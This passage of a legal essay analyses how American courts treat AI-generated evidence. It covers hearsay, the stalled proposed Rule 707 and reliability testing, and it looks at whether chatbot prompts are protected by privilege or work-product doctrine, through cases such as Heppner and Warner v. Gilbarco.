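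Roth proposes other safeguards. Before trial, the opposing party should be able to run the machine with different inputs and, where necessary, inspect its source code. At trial, that party could attack the machine's credibility with evidence of inconsistent outputs or of its designers' bias. For the riskiest machines, courts could require other evidence before convicting anyone.

### One speed from different sources

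The bystander's figure of 61 miles an hour could also come from an officer, a radar display or a language model that has processed a video of the car.

| Source | Is it hearsay under Rule 801? | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who testifies to having judged the speed | No, because the officer says it at the trial | All four hearsay dangers, which the defence can test |
| The same officer's notes, without the officer | Yes, though an exception may apply | All four, with no cross-examination |
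| Radar display | No, because no person asserted the figure | Poor calibration, or a reading from the wrong vehicle |
| Language model's answer | No, if the model worked out the figure | Misread video, false precision, an answer shaped by the prompt, possibly learned deception |

Radar is the simplest case. An officer can testify about what the display showed and where the device was pointing, and test records can show whether the device was accurate.

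A language model might calculate the car's speed from the time it takes to pass between two lamp posts. If the posts are 90 feet apart and the car takes 30 frames to cover that distance, at 30 frames per second, it is travelling at 90 feet per second, or 61 miles an hour. If the posts are really 80 feet apart, the speed is 55. If they are 90 feet apart but the camera recorded only 25 frames per second, the car took 1.2 seconds and was doing 51. Jurors who hear "61" will not suspect that an error of this size is possible, whereas an officer would probably have said "about sixty". The model might also have skipped the calculation and taken the figure from a voice on the soundtrack. The video still exists, though, so another expert can measure the speed again, which nobody can do with an officer's glance.

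Niemeyer held that the printout was not testimonial mainly on the ground that only people make statements. That reason still applies to this language model, but some of his other reasoning does not. He noted that the printout described the present condition of the blood, whereas the model describes a past event. He also noted that the machine could not distinguish a medical test from a police one, but a prompt that mentions a prosecution may affect the model's answer.

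### People's claims in a model's words

A language model can act as either the chromatograph or the typewriter in Niemeyer's comparison. If the bystander types that the car was doing 61 and asks a chatbot to turn this into a formal report, the chatbot acts as a typewriter and the report contains her assertion. The same applies to synthetic speech. *AI-generated evidence in California courts* (Cole, 2026) describes a sentencing in Arizona in May 2025 at which an AI recreation of a man killed in a road-rage incident addressed the court in words his sister had written.

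Many outputs combine machine-generated data with human claims. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, which a federal court in Tennessee decided in July 2025, an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI and radar data with "real-world observations". The court held that the report was not hearsay because it contained raw data generated by a machine or algorithm. That stretches the term "raw data". If any of the observations came from people, the report depended partly on claims that nobody could cross-examine. *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, warns against extending the ruling to a litigant who feeds a story into a chatbot, and expects courts to treat the result as the litigant's own assertions, reworded.

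A harder case arises when the model changes the information people gave it. Suppose three bystanders put the car's speed at 50, 60 and 73 miles an hour, and someone gives their accounts to a model and asks for its best estimate. The model averages the three speeds and gives 61. No person asserted that figure, so on a literal reading of Rule 801 it isn't hearsay, although its only basis is three untested claims. Cole describes a similar paradox in California law, where the hearsay rule is less likely to cover output the more autonomously a system produces it.

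Section 129 handles this example better. The party offering the estimate would have to prove that the bystanders' figures were accurate, and they can't all be, because they contradict each other. An American judge could reach a similar result by treating the bystanders' accounts as hearsay within the model's answer and requiring a separate ground for admitting them. But the judge would have to know about the accounts, so a party who offers a model's answer should have to produce the whole prompt. The prompt may also reveal a leading question, such as a request to confirm that the car was doing about 60.

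### Testing the process

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn say they think courts are too preoccupied with witnesses. They observe that a court assessing a handmade chair would naturally question the craftsman, but that the safety of a mass-produced chair depends on the design, the machinery and the quality checks. They call evidence process-based if its reliability comes from a standard procedure rather than a particular person. A sales receipt is process-based even though a clerk scanned the goods, because any other clerk would have produced the same receipt. Cross-examination is a poor way to probe a process, so they would give litigants more access to it and more opportunity to test it.

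Cheng and Nunn criticised *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use an absent chemist's sworn certificate to prove that a substance was cocaine. They saw the certificate as the product of a process. Roth replied in *Beyond Cross-Examination* that most evidence mixes people and processes, and that the certificate also contained the chemist's personal assurance about how the machine had been maintained. If cross-examination is useless because the chemist won't remember the test, the remedy is to disclose the maintenance logs. Roth would also extend testing to people, since jurors may learn more from the error rate of an expert who compares hairs by eye than from a dramatic cross-examination.

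The reply is persuasive, and the way language models work supports it. A model's answer comes from a process, but one less standardised than a receipt's, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A useful test would measure the model's error rate by running it many times on videos of cars travelling at known speeds, filmed from similar angles. Roth points out, however, that error rates can show how often DNA software implicates the wrong person, but can't so easily show whether a reported likelihood ratio of ten trillion is ten times too high.

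Unlike a chromatograph, a language model can answer a lawyer's questions, though its answers about itself may be weak evidence. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it says only if, among other things, it really is about the model that produced it. Otherwise it is mainly evidence of where the words came from. The defence would learn more by removing the soundtrack and running the model again than by asking it how it measured the car's speed. If the answer falls from 61 to 52, jurors have good reason to doubt the first figure, even if the model's explanation is convincing.

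### Can a language model assert anything?

Kozinski assumed that a program can assert something, but philosophers disagree about this even for language models. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give arguments on both sides. In favour of assertion, chatbots are useful partly because they inform people, and they present some sentences as fact and others as fiction. They also defend, explain and sometimes withdraw their claims. But assertion seems to require understanding, and many theories also require beliefs or intentions, including an intention that the listener recognise what the speaker is trying to do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without the right intentions, a model's sentences don't even have a literal meaning.

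Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but one that developers have further trained to be correct may meet it. As Williams and Bayne explain the account, the second requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that current chatbots have any interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button, since the thermometer responds to complaints without being punished by them.

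Others, including Cappelen and Dever in *Making AI Intelligible*, think such requirements are too closely modelled on people. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't supplied a better theory. A related challenge, quoted in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), is to explain why an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words, even though a passenger can learn the gate number either way.

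One compromise is to treat the machine as speaking for somebody else, as a child does when her father sends her to buy flour. That suits a company's customer-service chatbot. A German court took a similar approach on May 12, 2026, when it held a cosmetic surgery clinic responsible for its chatbot's false claims about two doctors' qualifications. The ruling was not yet final when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model that estimates the speed of a car, because the developer and the user may both have no view about the speed. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots' outputs "proto-assertions", an intermediate category based on how children learn to assert.

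Rule 801 requires a person, so even a model that asserted things in the fullest sense would make no statement. If Congress deleted the word "person", courts would have to decide whether models intend to assert anything, and Butlin and Viebahn's account suggests that the change would achieve little. The oath works by giving witnesses something to lose. The threat of a perjury charge can't make a model without interests more truthful, and nobody yet knows how to prosecute a model that has them. The amended rule would exclude accurate machine output along with unreliable output. It makes more sense to keep "person" in the definition and test machine output for reliability, as the proposed Rule 707 would do by applying the standard for expert witnesses.

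## Machine opinions and the reliability test for experts

Ordinary witnesses in American federal courts testify mainly about what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions that draw on specialised knowledge. Jurors often can't tell a good expert opinion from a bad one, so Rule 702 requires the judge to check the opinion before they hear it. The party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets four requirements. The table applies them to an engineer's estimate of a car's speed from its skid marks.

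| Rule 702 requirement | The engineer |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | Jurors can't turn the length of a skid into a speed |
| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | She measured the skid and examined the road |
| (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods | She used the standard formula, in which speed in miles an hour is √(30 × length in feet × friction) |
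| (d) The opinion reliably applies those methods to the case | She used the friction value for the road as it was that day |

A car that skids 177 feet to a stop on a dry road with a friction value of 0.7 was doing about 61 miles an hour. If rain had cut the value to 0.4, the car was doing about 46. An engineer who used the dry value for a wet road would satisfy (c), because the formula is sound, but would fail (d).

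In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing a method might consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong results and whether other specialists accept it.

### Conclusions without an expert

An expert who relies on AI has to meet the same test. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes one who used ChatGPT to help write his report for a lawsuit. But a party can also present an AI's output without calling an expert. For example, a police officer might run a facial-recognition program and tell the jury whom it matched. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The party might not even need the officer, because Rule 902(13) allows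 a written certificate to authenticate a computer's output.

The hearsay rule doesn't cover machine opinions, since no person made the statement. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but it is a rule about authenticity and normally requires only enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable jury. According to an abstract by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

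The committee began working on AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, and published a two-sentence proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. The first sentence covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", as quoted in Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence*. A court could admit such evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The second sentence exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

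Under this functional test, the judge imagines a person giving the same conclusion in the witness box and asks whether that person would need to be an expert. Nobody has to decide whether the machine holds an opinion or understands the subject.

Whether Rule 707 applies can still depend on how the judge describes the machine's work. Rule 701 lets ordinary witnesses estimate a car's speed by eye, because this takes no specialised knowledge. If a language model is given a video of a car and outputs "61", a judge who sees this as estimating the speed could treat the output as an ordinary opinion, outside Rule 707. The judge would be more likely to apply the rule if they saw it as calculating the speed from the frame rate and the distance between two lamp posts. Lourie could likewise choose how to describe the chip-design software in *Oasis*.

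### Measuring and judging

The exemption for simple instruments was meant to relieve parties of having to prove that a thermometer works. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that the committee's example, a mercury thermometer, isn't a machine, and that a Google Maps result is very different from a thermometer reading.

A tool's simplicity is a poor guide to whether its output needs checking. Cellebrite, which police use on seized phones, is complicated software, but when it only copies a phone's contents, the output contains no opinion. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that such a copy may need no expert, but that output from an AI tool that searches the copied data for patterns or relationships should face a stricter test. Roth, who proposed safeguards for machine evidence in 2017, made the same distinction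 between extracting messages and deciding who counts as a "key contact".

That line is harder to draw for devices that measure, because measurements contain inferences too. Many breath testers estimate the alcohol in a driver's blood by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. If a particular driver's ratio is 1,800, a reading of 0.08 should be about 0.069. But the assumption is the same for every driver, and a technician can check the rest of the device with gas of known strength. Nobody has a reference sample for "key contact". Whether someone can check an output against a known standard therefore seems a better test than whether the device is simple. By that test, a language model's estimate of speed is closer to a measurement than the same model's opinion about who ran a drug ring.

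### The comments and the redraft

The committee held hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026. Its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments, and the minutes of its May meeting record 59 received by the deadline. Of the 59, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

On May 7 the committee decided not to proceed for now. Members considered three redrafts. One required an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at the trial so that someone could be cross-examined. Members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require an expert but would let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, "in exceptional circumstances". A party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

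The redraft changes "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" and replaces the exemption for instruments with one for facts beyond reasonable dispute, which courts can accept without proof under Rule 201. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, gave the example of distances on Google Maps. The Justice Department objected that judges would differ about which technologies qualify. Roth expected courts to agree after a period of transition.

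The definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives people have set. It is broad enough to include a thermostat, but this does little harm because a thermostat's output would rarely be expert opinion if it came from a person. The more serious risk is that the definition excludes too much. Software that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect arguably makes no prediction, recommendation or decision, so the rule might not cover it, even though coding mistakes have altered such figures in real cases.

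The full rules committee, which supervises the evidence committee, also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The next step was a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers at an October 15 meeting listed in PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice treated the need for any rule as still open.

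It is unclear whether the October meeting settled anything about Rule 707. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the next day on fabricated recordings, which the committee is handling in a separate draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years as of May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

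### The objections

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, complained that the draft never defined "machine" and that, read literally, the term covered any computer printout. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a printed email would not be expert testimony if a person read it aloud. But parties could still have spent time and money arguing about ordinary records, and the committee largely accepted the objection by changing the term.

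In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department wrote that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Roth replied that a judge can also admit Cellebrite's analysis through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, and she called that option untenable. Roth's argument is stronger, because the power to demand an expert protects a defendant only if the judge uses it.

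Shapiro also argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Owens answered that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association made similar comments. Both accounts may be accurate, because most federal defendants plead guilty and an AI match can influence the outcome of a case without any judge ruling on it. A rule about trial evidence would therefore reach only some of the cases that worry defenders.

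A more awkward objection is that the rule would legitimise the evidence it is meant to control. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. In its draft note, the committee answers that the rule isn't meant to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI evidence, and that they ordinarily won't be able to meet its standards without an expert. Parties can already offer AI evidence without meeting those standards, so the rule would make things worse only where judges who now exclude AI opinions began admitting them because the rule allowed it.

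The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the proposal because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. But testimony in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected to applying "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machines. Capra answered that an expert who relied on AI would then face two tests, one for the machine and another for the testimony.

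Bellin would leave the expert rules alone and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness could then not repeat ChatGPT's conclusions, just as they could not repeat a neighbour's, unless an exception applied. Excluding AI output by default would close the gap more firmly than Rule 707. Bellin expects the exceptions to let good evidence through, but many of them fit machines badly. The residual exception, Rule 807, would suit AI better, but it requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, so a judge applying it to a model would again have to assess the model's reliability.

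### "Reliable" for a general-purpose model

A gas chromatograph does one kind of job, which a laboratory can test, but a general-purpose model might estimate a speed in one trial and compare signatures in the next. The committee's draft note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers to 50 physics problems would therefore be little evidence that it can measure speed from a video. A party would have to test a particular version of the model on a particular task, with similar instructions, and repeat the test when the developer changed the model.

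Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the system keeps records that let others reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. Testing is more important because developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret and because a neural network's answers are hard to explain. A judge following the note should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, but the party offering it can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and with studies showing a low error rate. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, committee member Judge Sullivan had said earlier that the lack of a witness who can explain how a machine learns "doesn't mean it's not reliable". Drug regulators similarly approve some medicines because trials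 show they work, even when nobody fully understands how.

Published benchmarks are a tempting substitute for such studies. Suppose a benchmark shows that one model guesses on 59% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, while another guesses on only 4%.

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a lawyer would be mistaken to tell a jury that a model with a 59% rate is wrong more often than not. The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes.

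| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of the answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 24 | 576 | 6% |
| 600 | 59% | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| 950 | 59% | About 30 | About 20 | 3% |

A model that guesses freely can thus give more trustworthy answers than a cautious one, provided it knows enough. The guessing rate is still useful because it shows whether a model tends to decline to answer when it doesn't know, and judges worry about experts who never admit ignorance. But a guessing rate on factual questions doesn't show whether a model would decline to estimate a speed from a blurred video.

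### From an error rate to one answer

Suppose a party commissions the right test and runs the model on 1,000 videos of cars travelling at known speeds. It gets 18 of 900 wrong in daylight and 30 of 100 wrong at night. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, but if the disputed video was filmed at night, the relevant rate is 30%. Rain or an unusual camera might raise it further, and as more conditions are matched, there will eventually be too few similar videos to give a dependable rate. How serious an error is also depends on the case. An estimate that is six miles an hour too high could decide the case if the speed limit was 55, but would hardly matter if the limit was 30.

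Searches create a different problem. If a facial-recognition program wrongly matches only one pair of faces in 10,000, police who compare a picture of a robber with photographs of a million other people should expect about 100 false matches. Even if the robber's photograph is also in the database and the program finds it, a match chosen at random has about a 1% chance of being the right one. An officer who told the jury that the program is 99.99% accurate would be correct about single comparisons but would badly mislead them about how likely it is that the program matched the right person.

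The party may also have picked the answer from several attempts. If a model gives a favorable estimate one time in ten, a party that asks it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one. An error rate from a neutral test does not apply to an answer selected this way, which is a strong reason to make parties disclose every attempt and not just the prompt that produced the exhibit.

Requirement (d), which the redraft repeats for AI, is meant to catch such problems by making the judge look at how the method was applied to the facts. A lawyer can ask the engineer which friction value she used and why. With a model, the opponent has to rely mainly on rerunning the video with small changes. If the answer is unstable, the judge has a reason to exclude it, however well the model performs on average. A stable answer can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

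## Privilege: whether an AI system is a tool or a third party

An opponent who wants to rerun a model's estimate, or count the attempts behind it, needs the prompts. The party who typed them may claim they are confidential. In American law, attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine might protect them. In February 2026, two federal courts applied these protections to chatbots and reached opposite results.

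### Two protections and how people lose them

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice, provided they intend to keep the communications confidential and do so. If a driver tells her lawyer that she was looking at her phone when she hit a cyclist, the cyclist can't make the lawyer repeat it. Without that assurance, she might hide the fact from her lawyer, who needs to know it to advise her. If she tells a friend the same thing, the cyclist can call the friend as a witness. If she shows the friend her lawyer's letter of advice, she normally loses the privilege in the letter because she has not kept it confidential.

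Courts make an exception for people who help a client and a lawyer understand each other. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Friendly extended the privilege to an accountant who worked for a tax law firm and compared him to an interpreter. The client must still be seeking the lawyer's advice, not the accountant's.

The work-product doctrine protects preparation for litigation. It comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank, its owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors, and the Supreme Court refused to let the other side read his notes. The Court later said that the doctrine "shelters the mental processes of the attorney". Here, unlike in patent law, "mental processes" refers to what a particular lawyer actually thought.

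Work-product protection is easier for an opponent to overcome than privilege, but it survives more sharing. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that an opponent can obtain work product by showing substantial need and undue hardship, though judges protect mental impressions and strategy more closely than collected facts. McGrath North (2026), a law firm, notes that telling any third party may end the privilege, whereas work-product protection ends only if the material goes to the opponent or becomes likely to reach them.

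### *United States v. Heppner*

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences. He typed in some of what his lawyers had told him and later shared the results with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents.

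Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of the privilege. First, they were not communications with a lawyer, because Claude isn't one. Some commentators had argued that this didn't matter, because typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make anything privileged either. Quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, he wrote that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as a client's relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline, and he found that nobody could have such a relationship with Claude.

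Second, the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' prompts and Claude's replies, train on both, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. Rakoff held that the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and pointed out that Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer. That is weak evidence of Heppner's purpose, because the reply was given to someone else in another conversation, and a man who asks for a defence strategy probably wants legal advice.

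Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have acted like "a highly trained professional" working as the lawyers' agent. He applied a human-source test to the relationship that creates the privilege, but was open to a function test for a lawyer's helpers.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when he created them. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a litigant's own preparation without requiring a lawyer to direct it.

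### *Warner v. Gilbarco*

Rakoff announced his decision on February 10, a week before he published his reasons. On the same day, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the other way in a discrimination suit, as Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports. Sohyon Warner had sued her former employer, Gilbarco, and by then was representing herself. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti called this "a fishing expedition" that sought "her thought process" rather than any existing document, according to JD Supra's *Landmark AI Rulings Impacting All*.

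Gilbarco argued that Warner gave up any protection by typing her material into ChatGPT. Patti replied that such programs are "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them behind the scenes. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that Gilbarco's argument "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

Different facts explain most of the conflict. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti considered only work product, not attorney-client privilege. Warner represented herself, so the absence of a lawyer was not an issue. The standards also differ, since the federal civil rule, Rule 26(b)(3), covers documents prepared "by or for another party", while in criminal cases the Second Circuit protects material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". *Gen-AI Functions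 as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff partly because the Second Circuit's precedent bound him.

Patti could have reached the same result without his best-known phrase. Even if ChatGPT were a person, Warner could have discussed her case with it without losing work-product protection, just as she could have with a friend, provided that Gilbarco was unlikely to find out what she said.

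### The real disagreement

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, another discrimination case brought by a plaintiff without a lawyer, the employer wanted Archie Morgan to name the AI tool he was using. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers. But she also read the history of Rule 26 as showing that amendments in 1970 deliberately extended protection to a party's own preparation. That reading is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's rejection of *Shih*, a civil case under the same rule. Rakoff thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, while Dominguez Braswell thought it protects litigants' thinking as well, and later judges would argue about this difference.

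They also disagreed about privacy. Rakoff held that Heppner could not reasonably expect his exchanges to stay confidential. Dominguez Braswell observed that nearly all electronic communication passes through a company's systems, and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all privacy. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots because they "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to disclose sensitive information.

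Patti protected Warner because ChatGPT is not a person, whereas Dominguez Braswell relied partly on how much chatbots feel like people. Her argument explains why users expect privacy, but it doesn't show that anyone promised it. Someone who confides in an indiscreet friend also expects privacy but has no legal protection. Her comparison with email is stronger because it depends on what the company does with the messages.

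Morgan still had to disclose which AI tool he used, because he hadn't explained how its name would reveal his thinking. The table compares the work-product rulings of 2026.

| Case | Who used the AI | Did work-product protection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (federal court, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Heppner* (federal court, New York) | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No |
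| *Morgan* (federal court, Colorado) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not to the tool's name |
| *Tate Group* (Texas Business Court) | A principal of a company with lawyers | Yes, but the company had to disclose what it had fed into ChatGPT |
| *Assini* (New York state court) | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Shealy* (Massachusetts) | The partner of a plaintiff with lawyers, at the plaintiff's request | No |

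Litigants without lawyers won each time, so the dispute is now about litigants who have them. The judge in *Tate Group* applied a Texas rule that expressly covers a party's own mental impressions. The judge in *Shealy* followed *Heppner* and would protect such material only if a lawyer had directed the use of AI, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). Under that approach, hiring a lawyer can reduce protection for a client's own notes, an odd result for a doctrine meant to help people prepare their cases. As of July 2026, the federal appeals courts had not yet addressed the question, according to Spencer Fane.

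Protection for private preparation does not cover testifying experts. In a case against Shell, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert had used to narrow the documents for her report, although the order was on hold in July. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge has since ruled that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. An opponent can therefore obtain the prompts needed to test an expert's use of AI.

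AI agents make it less clear what counts as sharing a file. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over a trademark, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files and argued that he had uploaded nothing because they stayed on his drive. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a magistrate judge in Kansas held on December 2 that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. The ruling interpreted a protective order in that case, not the law of privilege, but a court could reason similarly about a client's own files.

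### Did Rakoff treat Claude as a person?

In *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argue that Rakoff "anthropomorphized" Claude. They say he should have asked first whether Heppner's information was privileged, and then whether using a tool had ended the privilege. Sharing a secret with people is risky because they may testify about it, have to hand it over or choose to reveal it. McCormack and Klapper think Claude can do none of these things. Langan and colleagues summarise and dispute their article.

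Rakoff's wording gives them some support. He wrote that Heppner had shared "the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude", and elsewhere listed Claude and Anthropic as separate recipients. His answer about ordinary software also addresses only part of the objection. Using a word processor doesn't create a privilege, but a letter that a client writes to a lawyer on one can be privileged, even though the word processor isn't a lawyer. If Heppner was preparing notes for his lawyers, the relationship that mattered was the one he had with them.

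The criticism doesn't prove that Rakoff reached the wrong result. Claude helped produce the reports, so they were not simply Heppner's notes, and under *Kovel* the privilege does not cover advice that a client seeks from the helper instead of the lawyer. Even if Claude is only a tool, the company that runs it, Anthropic, is a third party, with employees who can testify and files that a court can demand. Confidentiality should depend on what that company may do with the data.

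Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, agrees with the outcome but argues that Rakoff relied on the broadest rights Anthropic reserved without examining which version of the product and which training settings Heppner had used. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling would deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Their argument goes too far if the defendant was writing to a lawyer, because Friendly had accepted even an interpreter whom the client brings along. But Rakoff's view of confidentiality would still put privilege for the translated letter at risk.

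Langan and colleagues reply that training is itself a risk, because a model trained on Heppner's chats might reproduce them for a stranger. Researchers have already extracted passages of training text from language models. Langan and colleagues concede that the risk may be tiny but say it isn't "literally zero". The risk that an email provider will leak a message isn't zero either, and courts don't require clients to eliminate it. They also suggest that a chatbot with a memory does some of what an interlocutor does, although the dictionary they cite defines an interlocutor as "a person".

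### Is a chat record part of the mind?

A user might claim protection with the more ambitious argument that the record is part of their own thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he learns. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. The argument is functionalist because it identifies the belief by its role rather than by whether it is inside his head.

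"The Extended Mind" does not treat everything a person writes down as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts it without checking, and he probably accepted each entry when he wrote it. Heppner's reports fit these conditions badly, because Claude may have suggested arguments that he had never considered and might have rejected. His prompts fit a little better where they recorded what he already believed. A person who kept years of plans in an AI assistant and acted on its reminders without question would be much closer to Otto.

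Other philosophers, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that relying on a thing doesn't make it part of the mind. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their theory would not help a court decide whether an AI system is a tool or a third party, because they accepted that other people could hold parts of someone's mind, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. On this view, some of what a person has entrusted to a close friend could also be part of their own mind, yet courts can make the friend testify.

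### The "contents" of the mind

The argument seems to fit better under the Fifth Amendment's rule against self-incrimination, because judges applying that rule do talk about the contents of a suspect's mind. The rule bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. It covers only acts that communicate something, so police can compel a blood sample. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), Justice Stevens contrasted making a suspect surrender the key to a strongbox with making him reveal the combination to a wall safe, which has to come from his mind.

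But the rule protects a person's thoughts only from compelled disclosure. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the contents of voluntarily written papers merely because handing them over would be incriminating. Handing them over can itself be testimony, because it may confirm that they exist and that the person has them. Heppner typed his prompts freely and the FBI found the documents in a search, so the Fifth Amendment would not have protected their contents, however closely they reflected his thoughts.

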